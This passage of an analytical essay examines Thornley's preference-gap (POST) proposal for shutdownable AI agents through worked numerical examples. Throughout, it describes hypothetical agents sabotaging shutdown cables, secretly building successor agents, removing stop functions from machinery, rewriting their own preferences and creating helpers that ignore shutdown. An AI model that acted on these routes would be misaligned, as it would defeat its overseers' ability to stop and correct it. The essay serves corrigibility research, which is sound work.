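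Using the illustrative figures, suppose designers add a bonus to both totals whenever the agent mends the button. A neutral agent makes the repair, which takes 1 unit from its work, if the bonus is greater than 1 unit. The maximiser needs a bonus greater than 2.8. If a long life were worth 1,000 units more, the maximiser would need a bonus of about 453, but the neutral agent would still need only a little more than 1. So POST gives the agent no motive to repair the button, but it greatly reduces the bonus that designers would have to add. They would still have to make sure that the bonus rewarded a button that actually worked.

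### Building on top of the button

Salvage is one case of an agent disabling its button while pursuing something else. The lemonade stand is another. In Thornley's later version of that example, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button.

Thornley replies that this kind of obstruction is accidental. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. He argues that misaligned agents are hard to control largely because they try to undermine people's efforts, and this agent isn't trying to. So designers only need to provide enough separate ways to shut the agent down that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

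This seems right for the factory, because a factory built on one button is unlikely to cover another at the far end of the site. It is less convincing for salvage, because an agent that pulls out one cable for its valuable copper has the same reason to pull out every spare cable it can find, so these accidental failures are no longer independent. Carey had in mind computing resources as well as physical parts, and the agent would have just as much reason to repurpose a backup system that ran on the same computers.

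Some obstruction is also hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to anyone who runs such an AI. The stipend gives the owner a new reason not to press the button. Another reader suggests examining the AI's reasoning to see whether it counted the lower chance of a press as an advantage. A neutral agent wouldn't have counted it, but would still arrange the stipend if this increased its total at every trajectory length.

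Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a harder version of this objection in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*. He expects agents to avoid shutdown as a side effect of tricking people or hiding things from them, and he doubts that "incidental" describes this well. In his example, a paperclip agent secretly builds a second agent to carry on its work. If people found out, they would shut down the first agent and also fight the second. Even if nobody shuts the first agent down, secrecy helps because the second agent faces less opposition. Building it openly is therefore not better at every trajectory length, so the argument for honesty fails.

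Thornley answers that an agent that acts openly and survives has learned that people are more cooperative than it thought, which could make openness better at the longer lengths after all. Greenblatt finds it very unclear why people would have held back in such an unlikely situation. This disagreement matters because if the agent hides a project from the foreman, he loses his reason to press the button, even if the cable is in perfect condition.

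### When an early shutdown becomes impossible

The verdicts in the table assume that an early shutdown remains possible whatever the agent does to the cable. If the agent instead believed that cutting the cable would make early shutdown impossible, leaving it alone would allow both trajectory lengths, while cutting it would allow only the late one. The two options would then not be same-length lotteries, so the agent would have no preference between them. It would choose at random, and might cut the cable even if this reduced its late total from 6 to 1.

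The same failure could lead the agent to repair a cable. If it believed that a cable was completely dead, only a late shutdown would be possible without the repair, while both early and late shutdown would be possible with it. The agent might then repair the cable even if the job took most of its working day. In such cases it would be as willing to make a large sacrifice to restore its button as to disable it.

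Thornley answers that a competent agent never gives any trajectory length a probability of zero. This is sensible for a severed cable, since someone might splice it or send the signal by another route. However, designers create preferential gaps by training agents on choices where each option leads to a definite length. If an agent saw cutting its cable as another choice of this kind, choosing at random would be consistent with its training.

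A very unlikely trajectory length causes a different problem, because Neutrality gives the agent no reason to give it less weight. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an early signal would reach it after it cut the cable. It reasons that this could happen only if somebody had laid a second cable, and that the site would then be so well equipped that the agent would already have done 10 units of work. Cutting the cable therefore gives it 10 units in a short life and 5 in a long one, while leaving the cable alone gives it 2 and 6. With equal weights, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ cuts the cable because of a case that it is almost certain won't occur.

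Greenblatt makes a similar general objection, that dominance reasoning is extremely sensitive to what an agent expects in wildly unlikely situations, which training will never include. Thornley replies that expected utility maximisers must in principle consider such situations too, and that both kinds of agent can rely on rules of thumb in practice. A neutral agent might learn not to give anything up to change when it is shut down.

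That rule of thumb would protect the cable here. But the comparison with maximisers seems too generous, because a maximiser weights the strange case by its probability. If it overestimates its early total by 8 units in a one-in-a-million case, its expected total changes by 0.000008, whereas the same mistake changes the neutral agent's calculation by the full 8 units.

### When survival is evidence

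The agent's totals can also depend on what it would learn by surviving. In Thornley's example, an agent takes survival as evidence of its own power. Neutrality doesn't determine whether this agent resists shutdown, but Neutrality+ usually does. With equal weights, the agent scores resisting at 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown at 1 + 3 = 4, so it reliably resists. It scores the feeble attempt even higher, at 11.

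This effect should be weaker the easier the cable is to sabotage. If any agent with a pair of cutters could sever it, surviving afterwards is very little evidence of the agent's power. The effect would be stronger for a well-guarded button, which only a capable agent could disable.

Not being shut down early can also be evidence about the foreman, and this can give the agent a reason to repair its button. Suppose the foreman is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied with the work, and presses the button early only if he is dissatisfied. If he is satisfied, he also orders more materials, and the agent's total by late shutdown is 9. If he is dissatisfied, he orders fewer and the total is 3.

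If the cable stays damaged, the agent will probably reach a late shutdown whether or not the foreman is satisfied, so it expects about 6.2 units given a late shutdown. If it repairs the cable, it reaches a late shutdown only when the foreman is satisfied, so in that case it expects 9 units minus 1 for the repair, or 8.

| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
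| Carry on | 2 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Costly repair | 1 | 8 | 9 |

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ with equal weights therefore mends the cable. Thornley offers as reassurance that surviving with a working button is good news about people's cooperation, but this also gives the agent a motive for repair. It is the same poor motive that leads an indifferent agent to manage the news. Repair doesn't affect whether the foreman is satisfied, and it lowers the expected amount of work from about 6 units to 4.5.

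The motive can also favour sabotage. Suppose a ground survey will decide which of two building methods the agent uses. The fast, dangerous method would produce 9 units by late shutdown, and the slow, safe one would produce 3. The foreman will press the button early if the agent uses the dangerous method, so with a working cable, the agent reaches late shutdown only if the survey selects the slow one.

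If the agent leaves the cable alone, it gets 2 units in a short life and 3 in a long one, for a sum of 5. If it spends 1 unit cutting the cable before the survey, it expects 1 in a short life and about 4.8 in a long one, because many of its long lives now involve the fast method. That sum is 5.8, so it cuts the cable. This is particularly worrying because the foreman would be using the button for its intended purpose.

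Two things limit the danger. First, the agent has to act before the news arrives, as with the robot and the coin toss, because cutting the cable afterwards would leave it 1 unit worse off at both lengths. Second, the sabotage has to take fairly little work. In this example, the agent would leave the cable alone if cutting it took more than about 1.4 units of work.

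## Whether a preference-gap agent keeps its ability to obey the signal

Once a signal gets through the cable, something still has to stop the cranes. Thornley claims an advantage here over earlier designs. In a footnote, he says that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents act as if they were certain shutdown would never come, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to it. A preference-gap agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts only as if it couldn't change the probability of shutdown. It could therefore still prepare for a signal, just as someone who thinks they can't change when they will die might still write a will.

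Thornley is only partly right about the earlier designs. He cites as evidence the passage on heavy machinery in *Corrigibility*, where Soares and colleagues discuss their own variation on utility indifference. Armstrong's published version has the same fault. Holtman's agent does protect its own shutdown code, but not equipment that it would use only during shutdown.

Indifferent agents and preference-gap agents can both predict a press, so the difference between the designs doesn't lie in what the agents believe. Thornley contrasts his design with proposals to make an agent falsely believe that shutdown is impossible. Such a belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover that it was false. The belief might also distort the agent's other beliefs. If the agent was certain it couldn't be shut down, but its understanding of physics implied that it could, it might revise its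 physics. It would also see no point in a stop function for its cranes. A preference-gap agent can know that a signal may come and what the cranes will do afterwards, but it still needs a reason to act on that knowledge.

### The cranes again

Thornley doesn't work through a case of this kind, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the site agent does 5 units of work before an early signal, 10 before a late one, and 20 if no signal comes. Writing a stop function for the cranes takes 1 unit. If a signal comes and the cranes keep moving, the agent counts that as a loss of 10.

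| When the signal arrives | Without stop function | With stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Late | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Never | 20 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| Sum | 15 | 32 |

Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent writes the stop function, because the function leaves the agent better off if a signal comes but 1 unit worse off if none does, and "never" counts as one of the possible lengths. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent writes the function because 32 is more than 15.

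The agent would also write the function under many other weights. Let s be the share of the total weight that designers have given to lengths that end in a signal. Writing the function gains the agent 9 units at those lengths and loses it 1 unit at the others, so the agent writes it if 9s > 1 − s, which means s > 0.1. For a function that takes c units to write and prevents a loss of d, the condition is s > c/d. If the agent counted runaway cranes as a loss of 10,000 units and the function still took 1 unit to write, any share above one in ten thousand would be enough.

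An indifferent agent considers only the row for "never", where 20 is greater than 19. It leaves the function out however large the loss (Theorem 6). In this example it behaves like a preference-gap agent whose designers gave signals no weight, so Thornley's claim holds for any agent with a large enough s.

Neutrality+ also specifies how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving shutdown, a question Soares and colleagues left open. The agent will spend up to s × d. With equal weights, that is two thirds of 10, or about 6.7 units. Designers can raise or lower this limit by changing the weights or the loss.

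The loss of 10 gives the agent no reason to prevent the signal. Suppose it has no time to write the function but could spend 1 unit keeping the foreman out of his office. Its totals would fall from −5, 0 and 20 to −6, −1 and 19, so by Neutrality it lets him in. If the three cases were equally likely, an agent that maximised its expected total would keep him out, because it would expect nearly 19 units from a reliable way of doing so and 5 from doing nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's small change to the penalty had the same drawback. An advantage of preference gaps is that designers can make the agent care a great deal about shutting down well without making it care whether anyone shuts it down.

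The same arithmetic applies to whether the agent keeps its own shutdown code. Suppose deleting the code would free memory worth 0.1 units, and the agent counts failing to stop after a signal as a loss of 10 units. It keeps the code if s is more than 1%. In the earlier example with the same figures, Holtman's agent kept its code if it thought a press was more than 1% likely. Preference gaps therefore offer no clear advantage over his design here, although s is a weight that designers choose rather than a real probability like that of a press.

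### How much weight a signal gets

The weight that designers choose can be badly wrong. Suppose the cranes are on the site only this month, so there is nothing left to stop if the signal comes late. The late totals are then 10 without the function and 9 with it, and the agent gains from writing the function only if the signal comes early. If designers gave early signals 5% of the weight, the agent would leave the function out, because writing it would add 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for early signals and subtract 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for late ones.

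Designers have some reason to give early shutdown a low weight. In arguing that these agents can be useful, Thornley assumes that designers make them act as if early shutdown were unlikely, since otherwise they wouldn't invest in anything slow. In his investing example, the agent invests if early shutdown has less than two thirds of the weight, and here it writes the function if early shutdown has more than a tenth, so any weight between those figures would achieve both. Alternatively, designers could keep the 5% and make the agent count runaway cranes as a loss of 100, which would lower the threshold to 1%.

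They can't rely on the agent to adjust, because news of an approaching shutdown doesn't change the weights. Even if the foreman announces on Monday that he will almost certainly stop the site on Friday, an agent with a 5% weight on early signals leaves the function out.

Equal weights cause the opposite error, and they make the result depend on how finely designers divide time, because "never" is always a single length while the number of possible shutdown times can grow. With 99 possible shutdown times plus "never", the shutdown times get 99% of the total weight. The agent would spend up to 9.9 units on a stop function worth 10, even if it knew that the foreman would probably never press the button.

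In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley once suggested a rule that does use real probabilities. An agent could first discard every option that is worse than another under Timestep Dominance, the forerunner of Neutrality, and then choose the remaining option with the highest expected total. Neither choice about the cranes is dominated, so this agent would compare their expected totals. If its actions didn't affect the chance of a signal, it would write the function when a signal was more than 10% likely, which seems sensible.

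But the stop function may well affect the chance of a signal. A foreman who knows that the cranes will swing out of control may not dare to press the button. Suppose the chances of an early and a late signal are 5% each without the function and 30% each with it. The agent would expect 17.75 units without the function and 11.5 with it, so it would leave the function out and benefit from the foreman's fear of pressing the button. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the comparison remains 15 against 32, and the agent writes the function. Ignoring the probabilities makes the agent insensitive to news, but it also stops the agent from using dangerous machinery as protection against shutdown.

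The effect could run the other way. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might make an extra effort to ensure that a new subagent is corrigible, and so convince its programmers that it is corrigible itself. This would lower the chance of a press without manipulating them. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would gain nothing from that reassurance, and its only reason to write the function is what the cranes would do after a signal.

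### What the agent wants after the signal

The loss of 10 doesn't come from POST. Thornley stresses that an agent can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. The only restriction is that the agent should nearly always lose something it values by resisting shutdown, which in practice excludes agents that value resistance for its own sake. So two agents can both satisfy POST and have opposite attitudes to runaway cranes.

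The table gives the agent's totals without the stop function under two assumptions. In the first, the agent values everything built on the site, whether or not the agent is still running, so it counts the 3 units that cranes without the function would add after a signal. In the second, it cares about nothing that happens after a signal.

| When the signal arrives | With stop function | Without, if later output counts | Without, if nothing later counts |
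|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Late | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Never | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Leaving the function out is now better at every length in both cases, so neutrality applies and the agent reliably leaves it out, whatever the weights. An agent that cares about nothing after the signal saves the unit of work, as an indifferent agent would.

The agent that values later output goes further. Suppose the cranes arrive with a stop function, and removing it takes 1 unit. If the agent leaves it in place, its totals are 5, 10 and 20. If it removes the function, they are 7, 12 and 19. With equal weights, removing it gives a sum of 38 and leaving it gives 35, so the agent gives up the unit to make its cranes ignore the signal. An indifferent agent wouldn't, because it would consider only the case without a signal, where removal loses 1 unit. The preference-gap agent is the more dangerous of the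 two here because it prepares for a signal, which is also what made it safer before. How it prepares depends on what it wants to happen after the signal.

An agent could easily have such a preference, as Greenblatt's paperclip agent does in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*. Once its successor exists, shutting down the original doesn't change the long-run number of paperclips, so the agent has no need to resist.

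Thornley's example of a well-aligned agent leaves open whether the agent cares about what happens after shutdown. The agent prefers whichever trajectory results in a larger bank balance for its user, but Thornley doesn't specify when the balance is measured. If the agent has written a trading program that keeps adding to the account after shutdown, a balance measured at shutdown excludes those later gains. A balance measured a year later includes them, which gives the agent a reason to make sure the program keeps trading.

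The existing experiments can't show which attitude an agent would learn, because a gridworld run ends at shutdown and leaves nothing afterwards for the agent to like or dislike. Thorstad, who analyses those experiments, treats length in his formal statement as the length of the world. That suits a game that ends when the agent shuts down, but not a building site, which continues after the agent shuts down.

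Thornley also counts his proposal's training method as an advantage, since Armstrong and Holtman each specify a utility function without explaining how to instil it. But that method doesn't cover the stop function. Rewarding an agent for varying its trajectory lengths can produce the preferential gaps, and similar training can fix the weights, but designers would have to instil a dislike of runaway cranes by ordinary means. If they got it wrong, the agent might still satisfy POST perfectly.

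### When a trajectory ends

Under the definition used so far, a trajectory ends when the agent receives the signal. Two trajectories in which the signal arrives at noon therefore have the same length, even if the cranes stop at once in one and run for a week in the other. This allows the agent to prefer the first.

Designers could instead measure length up to the moment when everything the agent runs has halted. If the foreman was certain to press the button at noon, the trajectory would end at noon with the stop function and a week later without it. POST would rule out any preference between these two trajectories, so the agent would sometimes write the function and sometimes not. Giving it a stronger preference against runaway cranes wouldn't help.

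A competent agent wouldn't be certain, and under uncertainty some of the dislike would remain, but weaker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the signal comes early, and otherwise it comes late, after the job is done and the cranes are parked. Cranes without a stop function keep running after an early signal until the job is done, unless a power cut stops them at once, which is possible but very unlikely.

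| How designers measure length | Length | Without stop function | With stop function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to receipt of the signal | Early | about −5 | 4 |
| | Late | 10 | 9 |
| | Sum | about 5 | 13 |
| Up to actual halting | Early | 5 | 4 |
| | Late | about 8.5 | 9 |
| | Sum | about 13.5 | 13 |

If we measure length up to halting, the early total without the function describes only the lucky power cut, which does no harm. Cranes that disobey the signal fall among the late totals, where they make up about a tenth of the cases and lower the average from 10 to 8.5. With equal weights, the agent then leaves the function out. It would write the function only if the chance of an early signal were above about 13%.

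Measuring length up to halting has one clear benefit, however. Suppose the agent that values later output can spend 1 unit to remove a stop function from its cranes. If length ends with the signal, removal changes the totals at the two lengths from 5 and 10 to 7 and 9, so an agent that weights the lengths equally removes the function. If length ends with halting, removal changes the totals from 5 and 10 to 4 and about 8.8. The agent is worse off at both lengths, so it leaves the function alone. It treats the cranes' continued running as a longer trajectory, and it won't give anything up for extra length. This protection would fail only if the cranes could achieve more after an ignored signal than the agent could have achieved by working normally for the same time.

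If the trajectory is defined as ending at the shutdown signal, an agent can care about how its machines behave afterwards, which can give it a reason to fit a stop function or to remove one. Defining the trajectory as ending at halting takes away much of the reason to do either.

There are other arguments against measuring a trajectory's length up to halting. If a wreck counted as having halted, a collision would only shorten the trajectory of Thornley's rubbish-collecting robot, and the robot wouldn't wait a timestep for the road to clear. It is also hard to say when everything has halted. One reader of *The Shutdown Problem* imagined a robot that produces nanobots. People would have to press a separate button on each nanobot unless shutting down the robot shut them all down too. Thornley replied that the point was important and that he wasn't fully satisfied with his proposal on this point.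 If a single forgotten nanobot could keep a trajectory going, designers could learn very little from its length about whether they had regained control.

If trajectory length is measured only up to the shutdown signal, the length is fixed once the signal arrives, and POST no longer restrains the agent's preferences about what to do next. If the agent could still act, it might prefer to keep working. Thornley's set-up avoids this by assuming that the signal itself causes the agent to shut down immediately, so obedience doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. Utility indifference does provide a motive to obey, since an agent that observes a press pursues shutdown utility from then on. A preference-gap agent has no such goal unless designers add one, which makes it more serious if the agent deletes its shutdown code beforehand.

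Even a dislike of runaway machinery could delay the agent's own shutdown. After receiving the signal, the agent might want to stay on and keep checking that every crane was safe. If it counted every remaining hazard as a loss, it could always find another reason not to switch off. Soares and colleagues warn that any shutdown policy that requires an agent to dispose of dangerous materials may be open to what Nick Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", where the agent follows the letter of its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose.

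### Not caring what follows shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley says that designers will probably need to train preference-gap agents not to care about anything that happens after they are shut down. This training is meant to remove the agents' motive for building machines that outlast them.

Thornley's argument is about subagents, but it applies equally to cranes. Machines that obey shutdown and machines that ignore it behave in much the same way until people want them to stop. A preference-gap agent knows that it won't resist, so it expects to be shut down soon after that point. If it doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown, it doesn't care about the only period when the two kinds of machine differ. It therefore has little reason to build the disobedient kind. Thornley thinks this would also make it easier to train the agent to create only corrigible subagents, because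 the agent would have less reason to deceive its trainers about having learned that goal. He says he is uncertain about much of this.

Thornley's earlier suggestion, to train the agent not to care about what follows a signal, would stop it from giving up 1 unit to remove stop functions, since it would gain nothing in return. But this training would also remove its reason to write a stop function. The totals are 5, 10 and 20 without the function and 4, 9 and 19 with it, so the agent reliably leaves it out. The advantage that Thornley claims in his footnote depends on the agent caring about what follows a signal, so the training would remove that advantage.

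He doesn't expect the lack of concern to be enough by itself. He also wants to train the agent to value creating only corrigible subagents for its own sake, and designers could extend this goal to cranes. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 2 for fitting a stop function. Its totals with the function become 6, 11 and 21, which beat 5, 10 and 20 at every length. Neutrality then favours fitting the function, whatever weights the agent gives to different lengths. In this respect, a goal about the act of fitting a stop function is more dependable than a dislike of runaway cranes. However, the agent would care about having fitted the function, not about whether the cranes stop, so it would value a function that satisfied the goal but failed in use just as much as one that worked.

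Training an agent not to care about the future beyond its own shutdown would also affect its ordinary work. People usually want a building to stand for decades after the builder has left, but an agent that values only what happens while it is running has no reason to choose mortar that will last longer than it expects to run. Designers could make it value the building's soundness at shutdown, but they would have to do the same for every other lasting quality they wanted.

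A less drastic option would be to make the agent care only about what happens up to a short time after the signal, say an hour. Most of the danger from swinging cranes comes in that hour, so an agent that disliked the danger would still have a reason to fit a stop function. Most of the extra output from disobedient cranes comes later. If the 3 units were spread evenly over 30 hours, only 0.1 would fall within the first hour, and no agent would give up 1 unit to remove a stop function for that gain. The agent would still need to learn to dislike the danger, and designers would have to judge how long a safe halt takes, which might be days for a half-finished building.

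If the agent doesn't care at all about what follows, it will choose its equipment by price. Holtman suggests in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that if agents usually build their machines from parts on the open market, society could make sure that parts with a built-in stop function are always cheaper. With a saving of 1 unit, the agent's totals would be 6, 11 and 21 with the stop function and 5, 10 and 20 without it, so it would buy the stoppable cranes, as would an indifferent agent. But the saving wouldn't be enough for an agent that valued later output. Cranes that ignored the signal would give it 8, 13 and 20. With equal weights, it would still prefer them, because those totals add up to 41, compared with 38 for the stoppable cranes.

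## Whether the preference gaps survive self-modification and pass to new agents

A preference-gap agent allows shutdown because of its preferences, so those preferences are part of the shutdown mechanism. If the agent can rewrite them, it can disable the mechanism without touching any hardware. Similarly, an agent built with utility indifference would delete its shutdown code if doing so brought a slight gain.

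Most agents have a reason to leave their goals alone. If an agent that earns money for its user turned itself into one that collects stamps, it would earn less money, which is bad by the standards it has when it makes the choice. A preference-gap agent has the same reason to keep its preference for more work over less, but it doesn't obviously have a reason to keep the gaps. If the site agent rewrote itself to prefer long lives to short ones, it would live longer on average. But by its present standards a long life is neither better nor worse than a short one, so it is hard to see what it would lose by making the change.

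### How trading could close the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a positive reason to close them. In their example, two friends share a pizza, and either can veto a swap for a different one. These are some of their utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. So as a pair they have preference gaps, much like the committee whose members disagreed about long and short lives. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

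They can both do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Suppose that over 100 evenings they expect 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his on the second. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 30 evenings, so each friend expects to gain 30 units. If David loses his veto, the pair trades as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

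The argument needs only an agent that prefers option A to option B and has no preference between either of them and a third option, C. A suitable random commitment then makes A more likely and B less likely, while leaving the probability of C unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents will tend to make such commitments, or modify themselves to the same effect, until no such gaps remain. A preference-gap agent has this pattern wherever it prefers one long life to another and has no preference between either of them and some short life.

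*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies the argument to the button. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the foreman presses the button early on 40 days out of 100, and the agent does 2 units of work on each of those days. On the other 60 days, it does 4 units if the materials come late and 6 if they come on time. The agent could commit itself to getting the button pressed on 10 of the days with late materials. In exchange, it would prevent the press on 10 days when the materials are on time and the foreman would otherwise have pressed the button.

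| Kind of day | Before the commitment | After the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Early press (2 units) | 40 | 40 |
| No early press, late materials (4 units) | 40 | 30 |
| No early press, materials on time (6 units) | 20 | 30 |

The agent prefers this because short trajectories are as common as before and the long ones are better. One reader asked why anyone should mind, since the chance of a press hasn't changed. Another answered that the button exists so that people can choose when to press it. The agent now overrules the foreman's choice on 20 days out of 100.

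### Making a plan and keeping to it

The friends in the pizza example consider only the next swap when they trade, but the whole future when they sign their contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency, though they think it describes some real cases, such as traders whose designer plans ahead for them. Petersen (2023) shows in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent that plans ahead can avoid bad sequences of trades without closing its preference gaps.

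Suppose the ice cream customer has mint with chocolate chips. She swaps it for pistachio because she has no preference between the two, then swaps the pistachio for plain mint for the same reason. Each swap is acceptable by itself, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a seller could use it to take a customer's money step by step.

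If she can see both swaps coming, she has three possible results to choose from, and plain mint is worse than the mint with chips she already has. She can therefore keep the mint with chips or swap it for pistachio and stop there. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses among whole plans like this and, when several remain acceptable later, avoids any that is worse than an option it had earlier. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference. The customer has no preference between pistachio and plain mint, so she can refuse the second swap because she remembers giving up the mint with chips.

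Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents may rely on earlier plans. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that sticking to a plan to escape money pumps has problems of its own. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that the money-pump case for complete preferences depends on an assumption that is probably false. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that designers need to know what advanced agents will do, which may differ from what rationality requires. This seems right, and it means that proving a rule avoids losses doesn't show that a trained agent will follow it.

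### Acting as if the gaps had closed

Once the customer has swapped her mint with chips for pistachio, she will reliably refuse plain mint. Anyone who started watching then would conclude that she preferred pistachio to plain mint. Over many choices, an agent that keeps to its plans might come to behave just like one with complete preferences, which Petersen calls "trammelling".

He thinks it is mostly harmless when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. As soon as the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose arbitrarily.

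Options that the agent didn't foresee can lead to real trammelling, but Petersen proves a limit to it in cases without chance events. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. The agent will then always have at least as many options to choose among arbitrarily as there are classes. For a preference-gap agent, each trajectory length is a class, so the agent always keeps some freedom to choose between lengths.

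Wentworth objected that this addresses the wrong question. An agent might choose arbitrarily at the start between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, and then work to carry out its choice. If it chose the second, it would stop its operators from pressing the button, even though it could have chosen the first. Petersen replied that his rule was never meant to make an agent shutdownable by itself, and that Thornley's further conditions do that.

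In the same long comment, Thornley accepts that an agent that keeps to its plans will act as if it had completed its preferences. But he argues that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and never reverses a preference the agent already has. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to giving something up to resist it, so there is no gap there for trammelling to fill.

Trammelling might still affect the components of that choice. If the agent came to prefer a long life with 2 paperclips to a short life with 1, it would have a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that it could acquire this preference only by choosing between the two lives as certainties, and a competent agent never treats any length as certain. But DReST trains agents on exactly this kind of choice, so his answer also requires that agents don't carry plans over from training into their later work.

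In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley goes further and accepts completeness wherever it does no harm. In his view, a deployed agent will choose only between same-length lotteries, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has no gaps left to close among them. But the trade with the foreman's presses remains, because it makes long lives better and leaves short ones the same. By Neutrality, the agent would reliably make the commitment if it gave up nothing by doing so.

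### What the agent would lose by closing its gaps

Neutrality gives an agent a reason to keep its preference gaps in the simplest case, where closing them would make it resist shutdown regardless of what it learned. Suppose the site agent would do 2 units of work before an early shutdown and 6 before a late one. Rewriting itself to prefer long lives takes 0.1 units. The rewritten agent would then cut the cable, which would take 1 unit and reduce the chance of early shutdown from 50% to 5%.

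| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gaps | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Close the gaps | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

If the agent closed its preference gaps, its later self would waste resources on avoiding shutdown. This would leave the agent worse off by its own standards at both trajectory lengths, so it reliably keeps the gaps. Closing them would raise its expected total, but only by making a long trajectory more likely, which the agent ignores.

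The same reasoning can lead the agent to repair its gaps. Suppose it notices that a routine update will wear them away by the afternoon, and that preventing this would take 0.1 units. If it does nothing, its later self will spend 1 unit on the cable, and the totals will be 1 and 5. If it prevents the damage, they will be 1.9 and 5.9. It therefore makes the repair, although it would never spend 0.1 units on mending the cable. But it has to act while it is still neutral, because an agent whose gaps have already closed would see the repair as a threat to its long life.

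A large enough gain overrides this protection, as it does every other motive that Neutrality supplies. If deleting the code behind the gaps freed memory worth 1.5 units at both lengths, the agent would delete it, because the gain exceeds the 1 unit its later self would waste. If the later self could resist without giving anything up, the agent would delete the code for any gain at all. As with the cable, an indifferent agent would make the same choices in all these cases if the foreman's decision to press didn't depend on how the work was going.

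### When news gives the agent a reason to change itself

The case for keeping the gaps is weaker when the agent is waiting for new information. In a footnote, Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. According to Independence, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

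His example can be told as a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent has a long life and earns $1 in total. If it lands heads, the agent must either allow shutdown or resist:

- Allowing gives an 80% chance of a short life earning $1 and a 20% chance of a long life earning $6.
- Resisting gives a 20% chance of a short life earning $1 and an 80% chance of a long life earning $5.

After the coin lands heads, a neutral agent allows shutdown. It earns $1 in a short life whether it allows or resists shutdown, and in a long life it earns $6 if it allows shutdown and $5 if it resists.

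Before the toss, the agent also has to consider the long lives that will follow tails and earn only $1. Its long lives earn about $1.83 on average if it will allow shutdown after heads, and about $2.78 if it will resist, because more of them then follow heads. Short lives earn $1 in both cases. The agent therefore wants its later self to resist, although it knows that its later self will want to allow shutdown.

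An agent can get what it wants by rewriting its preferences before the toss. With equal weights on the two lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would accept a loss of up to about 47 cents at each length to do so, nearly a third of the $1.50 it expects to earn if it keeps its preferences unchanged. The trade with the foreman's presses works the same way, since the agent commits before it knows when the materials will come, and there it would give up at most about 0.17 units.

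A money pump could add to the pressure to self-modify. Suppose someone charges the agent 10 cents before the toss for a device that will force it to resist shutdown after heads, and another 10 cents after heads to remove the device. The agent would accept each offer separately and end up 20 cents poorer, without the device. If it foresaw the second offer, it would look for a change that it couldn't undo. Thornley recognises that such a threat might push neutral agents to change their preferences, and that the changed agents would resist shutdown in such cases.

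He mostly repeats his replies about managing the news, that the change will take a lot of resources and will probably be easy to notice. He adds that people can make it harder for an agent to modify its preferences.

These replies are less reassuring when the agent can easily modify itself. An agent that can't access its own parameters may find no change worth the effort. But an agent whose job includes training models already has the tools. If it runs hundreds of training jobs a week, people might not notice that one of them modifies the agent itself, even though the agent wouldn't want to hide it.

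### Copies and other new agents

An agent can also keep its own preferences but build another agent that doesn't share them. Soares and colleagues therefore required that any agent it creates also obey shutdown. POST includes no such requirement, and Thornley relies mainly on the difficulty of creating agents that don't obey shutdown.

An agent that wants help can copy itself just by copying its parameters, and an exact copy has the same preference gaps. To make a helper that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters to remove its neutrality while preserving its skills. This would probably require a training process, and the agent would then face its own alignment problem, because the helper might not do what the agent wanted. Thornley also expects that people could watch for agents making such helpers more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

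Suppose a helper adds 1 unit of work before an early shutdown and 3 before a late one. Copying itself takes the site agent 0.1 units, and training a disobedient helper takes 1. The agent's totals for early and late shutdown are 2 and 6 if it works alone, 2.9 and 8.9 with a copy, and 2 and 8 with the disobedient helper, so it makes the copy. It chooses the copy because copying takes less work than training. If renting another company's model took even less than running a copy, the agent would rent it whether or not that model obeyed a shutdown button.

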